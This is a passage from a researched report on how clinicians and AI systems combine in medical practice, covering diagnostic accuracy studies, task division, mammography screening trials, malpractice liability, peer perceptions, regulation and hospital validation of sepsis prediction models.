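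The best-known of these is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

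In an early clinical example from 2024, Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring, and their physicians scored much closer to the AI. Everett's team credits the redesigned system, though more of their participants had also used such tools before. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant, so poor collaboration was at least part of the problem in 2024.

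Newer results still mostly favour the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) tested an LLM system on the whole course of rare disease care. The system alone achieved full success in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%. A hospital that compared only physicians with and without the system would see a twelvefold improvement but miss that the system alone succeeded about twice as often as physicians using it.

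Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas, divided into six settings. They scored each probability estimate by how close it came to the truth. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Four of the settings use chest X-ray data published by Moehring, who co-wrote the study in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so these results may not be independent confirmation.

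The most informative result comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Its 100 cases were based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. In a randomised experiment, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored below the plans of leading LLMs working alone.

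The transcripts show part of the reason. Physicians left out many appropriate recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used the chatbot, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. So the physicians knew things the AI had missed, and replacing them with the AI would have lost that knowledge.

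The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. An automated grader marked plans down for each appropriate action they left out, including patient advice and follow-up. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was strict about omissions and that physicians may not see such details as their job. A doctor who writes a short plan could lose points for not listing things she would do anyway.

Evidence from routine practice is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't flagged. In 54% of those later scans, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but the 54% isn't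 an error rate, because treatment could have cleared some clots and patients who get a second scan aren't typical.

### Four zones for clinical tasks

If checking helps with some tasks and hurts with others, a hospital needs a way to tell them apart. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. The zones depend on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate, and on how often each is right where the other is wrong.

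Two counts capture both properties. The difference between the cases only the clinician gets right and those only the AI gets right shows who is more accurate. The smaller count shows how much the weaker of the two could add. The counts below are invented, and the tasks are plausible placements based on the evidence so far:

| Zone | Only clinician right, per 100 cases | Only AI right, per 100 cases | Possible task |
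|---|---|---|---|
| Human-dominant | 20 | 2 | Diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation |
| AI-dominant | 2 | 20 | Adjusting insulin doses in type 2 diabetes |
| Hybrid review | 8 | 20 | Planning care for questions usually sent to specialists |
| Disagreement resolution | 15 | 15 | Reading scans for pulmonary embolism |

In the human-dominant zone, the clinician should decide, and the AI could at best prevent two errors. Medical Economics mentions intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, as a diagnosis where physicians alone have matched or beaten AI, though that may change with the next model.

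In the AI-dominant zone, a clinician's overrides would be useful only if she kept her own answer more than ten times as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. In a randomised trial from 2023 that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial measured speed more than judgement, and a doctor still has to decide who should be on insulin. But once a patient is on it, having the doctor approve every change of dose could simply slow things down.

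Wu and colleagues' cases fit hybrid review, because the AI wrote better plans overall but physicians supplied actions it had missed. The AI could draft the plan, and the physician could add to it and remove anything harmful. The physician should have a definite reason for each removal, since physicians in these cases lost most of the available benefit by dropping good suggestions.

When the AI and the clinician are about equally accurate and fail on different cases, disagreement between them is a useful warning. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results for lung clots and 97% of its negative ones, so disagreements are few enough for another radiologist to settle. It is unknown whether the AI and the radiologists are equally accurate. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, reports a study in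 which people often knew the right diagnosis when AI models failed, and groups of several people and several models did best. This doesn't refute Emanuel and colleagues, because combining many independent opinions is easier than having one tired doctor judge when to overrule one model.

A single task can also span several zones. In the earlier example, the AI beat the radiologist on ordinary X-rays but not on portable ones, so the hospital should assign the two kinds to different zones.

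### Mammography as a tested division of work

The Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, tested such a division on real patients. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas.

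Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, close to the 50% that reading every mammogram only once would save. Screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline. Specificity was 98.5% in both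 groups, so the extra detection didn't come with more false alarms.

The higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5% against 73.8%, also needs careful interpretation. Together with the interval cancers, those percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding them early may save lives, and Lund University says most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. But two years of follow-up can't show how many women benefited.

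As a way to divide the work, though, the trial was a clear success. It cut the reading by nearly half without a detectable loss. That result is hard to dismiss because the trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

The trial's results don't justify leaving mammograms to the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read each of them. A clinic where only one radiologist already reads each mammogram can't expect the same saving. And because the AI both sorted the mammograms and marked them, the trial doesn't show how much each function contributed.

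### What comparisons of accuracy leave out

Higher accuracy in a study may not carry over to a clinic. In vignettes, the history has already been taken and the tests done. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance, not patient outcomes. Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence. When they altered details of their cases in ways that shouldn't affect the right recommendations, every model's performance fell.

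This is a good reason to test an AI locally before letting it work alone, but a weaker reason to have clinicians check every case indefinitely, because they may be no better at spotting the AI's errors in a clinic than in a study.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose an AI working alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them severe. With clinicians checking, the total rises to 70, but only one is severe. Counting a severe error as *w* minor ones, checking is better when

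45 + 5*w* > 69 + *w*

which means when a severe error is more than six times as bad as a minor one. A missed heart attack is surely more than six times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, so review could be worth its cost in accuracy.

That holds only if clinicians catch severe errors in particular. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. A reviewer may strike out a dangerous drug she sees on the screen, but she has to think of a missing test herself. Withholding the advice isn't safe either, since doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases.

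Finally, an AI's accuracy can drift when the patients, the scanners or the software change, so someone has to monitor it. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive results for lung clots, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped looking as hard. If they stopped looking as hard, their agreement with the AI would no longer reveal a decline in its accuracy.

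A hospital can notice drift without having a clinician check every case, by picking cases at random for an unaided reading and comparing the results. Khosravi and Huo propose a method for spending a limited budget on such comparisons. Each case gets a known chance of being repeated by a human alone and a separate chance of being repeated by the AI alone. These chances are higher when the result is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and lower when a repeat is expensive. A correction from a case with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times. In their simulations, the method beat a standard sampling method when one comparison was clearly harder to settle than the other, and did worse when both were equally hard.

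The sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. If the share of cases in which an AI misses disease doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of misses in a sample of 100 cases rises only from one to two, and nobody could tell that anything had changed. In a sample of 1,000, it rises from 10 to 20, which should be hard to overlook.

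## Liability, regulation and professional reputation

A clinician who has judged an AI's advice correctly can still have reasons to act against her judgement. A patient may sue her for ignoring a warning, or a colleague may think less of her for using AI. These pressures affect her decisions regardless of how reliable she thinks the system is.

### Who gets the blame

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany has to establish three things: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, she breached it, and the breach caused an injury. Without an injury there is no claim, however poor the decision was. Blame therefore depends on the outcome as well as on what she did with the advice:

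| | Patient does well | Patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | Nobody sues. Colleagues may give the credit to the AI. | The clinician, for not checking the advice, and the hospital. The developer less often. |
| Advice overridden | Nobody sues, whether she was right or lucky. | The clinician, for disregarding a warning that is now evidence against her, and the hospital. |

A radiologist who correctly dismisses 90 false alarms gets no legal credit for them if she also dismisses one real bleed. Clinicians also expect blame whether they follow the AI when it is wrong or override it when it is right. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns psychiatry, one physician said that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others worried about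 disagreeing with a tool that flags a suicide risk. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

In England, the hospital usually pays for negligence claims involving AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service, considers claims against the treating organisation far more likely than claims against AI developers, according to its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*. Its indemnity applies even when staff use AI in ways their employer hasn't approved, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. But the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system, because product liability law doesn't clearly define AI systems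 as products, New Law Journal reported in *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. NHS Resolution says a manufacturer may be liable when its system malfunctions, but advises hospitals to make sure their contracts let them recover the money.

### How people judge a doctor who rejects the advice

Legal scholars at first expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. The law favours standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation to give a nonstandard treatment seems to be taking a legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this expectation on a representative sample of US adults in March 2020. Each participant read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that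 dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians' opinions matter there the way jurors' opinions do in the United States.

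| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

For either dose, the doctor got a higher rating if the AI had recommended it. Among US adults in 2020, following the AI's recommendation raised the rating by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Ignoring the AI therefore lowered the rating more than departing from standard care did, which is close to the opposite of what the scholars had feared.

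In 2023, the AI's support raised US adults' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication because the ratings fell in the same order, but the pressure to agree with the AI was much weaker. The two teams recruited and excluded participants somewhat differently, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans changed their minds.

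Both papers also conclude that a doctor who receives nonstandard advice is about equally safe whether she accepts or rejects it. Their test used a generous margin, counting any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. In the 2020 data, accepting the advice scored significantly higher (5.09 against 4.55). The results are stronger evidence that accepting nonstandard advice carries no extra penalty than that the choice makes no difference.

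### A missed brain bleed

A radiology experiment looked more directly at what happens when a doctor overrules a correct warning. Bernstein and colleagues published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes it. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor needed a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug, which makes any bleeding worse. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued the radiologist.

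In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants then decided whether she had met her duty of care, defined for them as using the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

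An earlier experiment by the same team, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, used the same case and supplies some comparisons:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI (2025) | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed (2025) | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong (2025) | about 33% |
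| AI found the bleed (2025) | nearly 75% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read once (2026) | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist read before and after (2026) | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

Blame differed by 21.8 percentage points between one reading and two, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. Reading twice brought blame back to about the level without AI, though those two figures come from different experiments.

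The reason is less clear. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that participants penalised a doctor who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist rejected the finding in both versions. Participants may have thought that two readings showed more care, or that a first reading without AI showed independent judgement. Separating these explanations would have required a third version in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times with the AI's result in view. The difference matters to a hospital because a quick second look is much cheaper than a full reading without AI.

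### The pressure to agree or to order more tests

These results mean that a radiologist who worries about lawsuits is safest reporting disease whenever she or the AI suspects it. If she overrules a warning and is wrong, the AI's result counts against her. If she and the AI both miss the disease, the AI's result helps her slightly. A false alarm that she passes on rarely leads to a lawsuit.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags 45 of them along with 95 healthy scans. A radiologist using her own judgement correctly dismisses 90 of the false alarms but also dismisses two real bleeds. If she orders a further scan for every flag instead, she catches those two bleeds but adds 90 unnecessary scans. The extra scans may well be worthwhile for a brain bleed in a patient about to receive a clot-dissolving drug. For a tiny lung nodule that would probably never grow, they could easily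 do more harm than good. The threat of a lawsuit pushes her towards ordering them in both cases.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients bear the consequences through anxiety and follow-up tests. Radiologists have a clear incentive to order more tests, but no mock-juror experiment measures whether they do so for this reason, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

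Telling jurors about an AI's errors may weaken the pressure on radiologists to agree with it. Bernstein says in the Brown University report that people become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict an AI once they know that it isn't perfect. A hospital that knows how often its AI raises false alarms could therefore use that figure in court as well as on the ward.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time for a second reading against the lower legal risk. Virtual Radiologic runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the scan and may send the case back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Carey reports that the company adopted this order to avoid biasing its radiologists. It also leaves a record of an independent first reading.

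### What mock juries can't show

The participants in these experiments read a short text online, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate. A real jury would probably hear one expert defend the radiologist's reading and another attack it, and either expert's testimony could matter more than the workflow.

Deliberation could also enlarge the effect. Suppose a jury of 12 were drawn at random from each group. The chance that at least seven jurors would initially side with the patient is about 94% if the radiologist read the scan once, and 47% if she read it twice. If juries tend to reach the verdict that most jurors favored at the start, a 22-point difference between individuals becomes a much larger difference between verdicts.

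Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues point out that expected verdicts influence settlements, so jurors' opinions still matter in those cases. Carey quotes Virtual Radiologic's estimate that an average radiologist faces at least one claim every 100,000 studies, or about every seven years. At that rate, a radiologist is likely to face a claim during their career, although the risk from any one scan is small.

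The experiments also begin with cases where harm has already occurred, so they measure only the chance that a doctor is blamed for it. Her overall risk is that chance multiplied by the chance of harm. A radiologist who follows wrong advice because jurors would forgive her may harm more patients and so face more lawsuits. Even on purely selfish grounds, she should overrule advice that she has strong reason to think is wrong.

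### How patients and colleagues rate doctors who use AI

Patients and colleagues may judge a doctor for using AI even if nothing goes wrong and she never faces a jury. Reis and colleagues (2025) showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for a family doctor. Some didn't mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* reports that mentioning AI for any of these purposes lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment.

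*Public perception of physicians who use AI* (2025), JAMA Network Open's summary, describes the effects as fairly small, especially for administrative use. An advertisement is also an unusual way to learn about a doctor's software. A patient who already knows her doctor and hears why the doctor used AI for her scan might react differently. Reis and colleagues recommend giving that explanation, but they didn't test it.

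The effect among colleagues was much larger. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine in 2024 to rate a doctor who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The prescription was the same in every version, and only the use of generative AI, such as an LLM, differed:

| Doctor's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's experience of care (1–5) |
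|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify her own decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

It is reasonable to think that a doctor who lets an AI decide may be less skilled. It is harder to defend giving a lower rating to a doctor who uses AI to verify a decision, since checking is usually a sign of care. Presenting the AI as a check recovered only a little over half of the loss in the skill rating. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as useful for making accurate assessments, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customised for their institution at 4.96.

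Only around 7% of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list completed the survey, and those who did may hold unusual views. The stigma may also have faded, because it is harder to look down on colleagues for using AI when most of them do. By early 2026, 72% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey named at least one use of AI.

### Concealment and avoidance

Suppose a doctor thinks an LLM would help with a difficult case but expects her colleagues to think less of her for asking it. She can avoid it and lose correct advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, or she can use it secretly, which prevents anyone else from checking how she used it.

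A clinician who conceals her use of an LLM does damage beyond the one patient. When the LLM makes a mistake, she can't warn her colleagues without admitting that she consulted it. The patient's record presents the reasoning as entirely hers, so anyone who later investigates an error will look for its cause in her judgment rather than in the LLM's output. The hospital may also conclude that its staff hardly use LLMs and need no training.

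Fear of lawsuits strengthens the temptation to use unapproved AI tools. A hospital's image-reading AI may leave its warning in the patient's record, where a lawyer can find it. A chatbot on the doctor's own phone leaves nothing in the record unless she writes it down. She may therefore feel safer consulting the chatbot privately than disagreeing with the approved tool on the record, even though the hospital has tested only the approved tool.

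Reis and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured ratings, not concealment or avoidance. That doctors would respond to such ratings by hiding or avoiding AI use is an inference. Researchers could test it by asking clinicians anonymously about their recent use of LLMs and comparing the answers with their department's records.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that supply a high-risk AI system) must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Deployers (the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals) must assign competent, trained people to oversee it, according to SAIG, a website that explains the Act.

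Most of these duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI that reads scans will usually be a medical device, so its provider has until August 2028.

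*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and puts too little weight on design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control how many scans the hospital gives each radiologist. It would also be hard to prove in court that a radiologist wasn't aware of the bias when she accepted a wrong result.

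In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software can meet this condition even if clinicians never read the reasons and sources it displays. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. The Food and Drug Administration issued revised guidance on how it applies the exemption in January 2026.

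Britain relies mainly on the general law of negligence. Under two leading cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. NHS Resolution says no case has yet settled how this applies to AI. It tells clinicians always to check an AI's result before acting on it and to record why they followed or overrode it. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

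Professional regulators such as the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, hold individuals responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. HSJ (2026) reports that the council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, two of which led to investigations, and six more in the first half of 2026. The numbers are small, but a complaint puts a doctor's licence at risk, and a hospital's indemnity does not protect against losing it.

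The standard of care may also change. Sánchez notes that using AI isn't yet customary, so failing to use it isn't negligent. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could become liable for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now the safest use of AI is to confirm one's own judgement, but that jurors may come to see following AI advice as the reasonable choice.

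### Oversight without time or skill

All these rules assume that the clinician can catch the AI's errors if she tries. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, a proper check takes five minutes, and the doctor has two minutes per case. She can check 40 cases properly. If she picks them at random and catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks, the number she catches is

10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2

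With enough time, she would catch eight. If she lacks both time and experience, and catches only half of the errors she checks for, she would catch two. She is still responsible for all 100 decisions. Reminding her about automation bias doesn't give her more time or teach her to recognise a rare disease. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had training in LLMs and more than 12 minutes per case, so awareness and a reasonable amount of time may not be enough.

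*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. The department's guideline requires her to consult an AI, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The AI gives a 76% probability for one condition, which fits the symptoms, and she treats the patient for it. The patient actually has a much less likely condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. Under the usual principles of negligence, she is at fault if a specialist would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues argue that the department set her up to make the mistake by telling her to trust the AI and giving her little time to question it.

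Holm and colleagues propose no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where patients can't sue for damages but are paid for an unexpected treatment injury without proving that anyone was to blame. This would remove the threat of a lawsuit both for following the AI and for overruling it. They acknowledge the usual objections that such schemes cost more and may deter carelessness less. A no-fault scheme also wouldn't stop complaints to a regulator or change what other clinicians think of the one involved.

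A less drastic change is to make the institution responsible for whether oversight can work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by Green under which an institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, instead of relying on individuals to catch its mistakes. The hospital in Holm and colleagues' example would have to show that junior doctors in its emergency department can recognise the AI's errors in the time they have. If they can't, the hospital would have to give them more time, send the difficult cases to a senior doctor or stop using the tool for chest pain.

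## What hospitals do to produce informed use

A doctor rarely sees enough cases to learn how often an AI tool is wrong, but her hospital has the records to find out. The hospital also decides which tools she gets, whether anyone tests them, and what happens to her if she reports a mistake.

The table lists in order the steps a careful hospital takes. The last column is inferred from what clinicians learn from each step, not from trial results.

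| Step | What the clinician learns | Error it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool for a stated problem | What the tool is for, and what it isn't for | Overreliance outside that purpose |
| Local validation | How often it is right in this hospital's patients, and where it fails | Both |
| Silent trial | How many alerts to expect, and how many will be true | Both |
| Staff involvement | Why an alert fires and what to do about it | Mainly underreliance |
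| Training on known failures | What a typical wrong answer looks like | Mainly overreliance |
| Monitoring accuracy and overrides | Whether the original figures still hold, and which way staff are erring | Both |
| Error reporting without blame | Mistakes that colleagues have noticed recently | Mainly overreliance |
| Withdrawal | That the tool is off, and why | Overreliance on a failing tool, and distrust of the next one |

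### Choosing a tool for a stated problem

A hospital can measure a problem again a year later if it is as specific as "Our surgical wards start antibiotics for sepsis three hours too late," but not if it is as vague as "We should be using more AI." Writing the problem down can also show that AI won't solve it. If staff already suspect sepsis but the pharmacy takes three hours to deliver the drug, an AI alert will hardly help.

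When a hospital states a tool's purpose, clinicians also learn what its advice doesn't cover. If the hospital bought an image reader to find collapsed lungs, an unmarked X-ray is no evidence about tumours.

Convenience seems to drive many hospitals' decisions to use AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 90% of US hospitals with the market leader's record software used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50% of hospitals with other software. Hospitals that buy the leading software may also be larger and richer, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained in the 2025 survey after *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) adjusted for size, finances and membership of a hospital group. A tool that comes with the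 record software is easy to switch on, so a hospital can start using it without asking what problem it solves.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

The 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model was one of several independent tests of the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC across these tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is fairly good. A hospital that hadn't tested the model couldn't know how well it worked on its own patients.

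Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them, they looked at the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

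| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began too early to score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the sites still differed widely, even though all four had trained the model on their own patients. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases.

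The site with the best AUROC didn't have the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth. A nurse can therefore learn little from an AUROC in a sales brochure about how seriously to take an alert.

The last row of the table matters most for overreliance. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, that was 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The 60% applies only to the rest:

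0.60 × (1 − 0.301) ≈ 0.42

In Michigan the alert would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases in advance, and at Emory about 54%. An emergency nurse who knows this won't be reassured by the absence of an alert in a patient's first hour.

Staff also need to know how much work the alerts will bring. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, they would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which would reduce alert fatigue but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. They also suggest having a nurse check the patient at the bedside to sort true alerts from false ones.

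### Running the tool where nobody can see it

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients as they come in, but clinicians don't see the scores. Testing on old records can't fully replace this, because data may reach the record hours after their timestamps, and the test can then give the model a result that wasn't yet available.

Hiding the results also keeps the test from influencing its own outcome. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The patient then counts as a sepsis case, and the alert counts as correct, even if the patient had something else. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they note that sepsis rates didn't change after the switch.

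The problem could also have biased the comparison between the two versions. The old model kept running silently after the switch, so only the new one could prompt doctors to order the treatment that would make its prediction count as correct. The gap between the versions is probably too large for this to explain fully. Running both silently would have been a cleaner test, but Wong and colleagues say that wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital that has never had an alert can run the cleaner test, but only before it switches the alert on.

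The trial has to last long enough to measure what share of cases the tool finds. If the true share is 80%, a hospital needs about 60 cases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which takes six months at ten cases a month. The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if the tool flags a patient who seems to be in danger. It could have one person outside the ward review the most urgent alerts, though this would make the test slightly less clean.

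A silent trial can also show whether the tool is faster than the staff. An accurate alert is useless if it fires after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, and it leads her to expect nothing new from later alerts. At the four health systems, correct alerts came before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan, where the model was least accurate overall.

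### Getting staff to respond to a good alert

Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis alert called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) and studied both its accuracy and how staff used it. When clinicians evaluated an alert, they recorded whether they agreed with it. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than the others.

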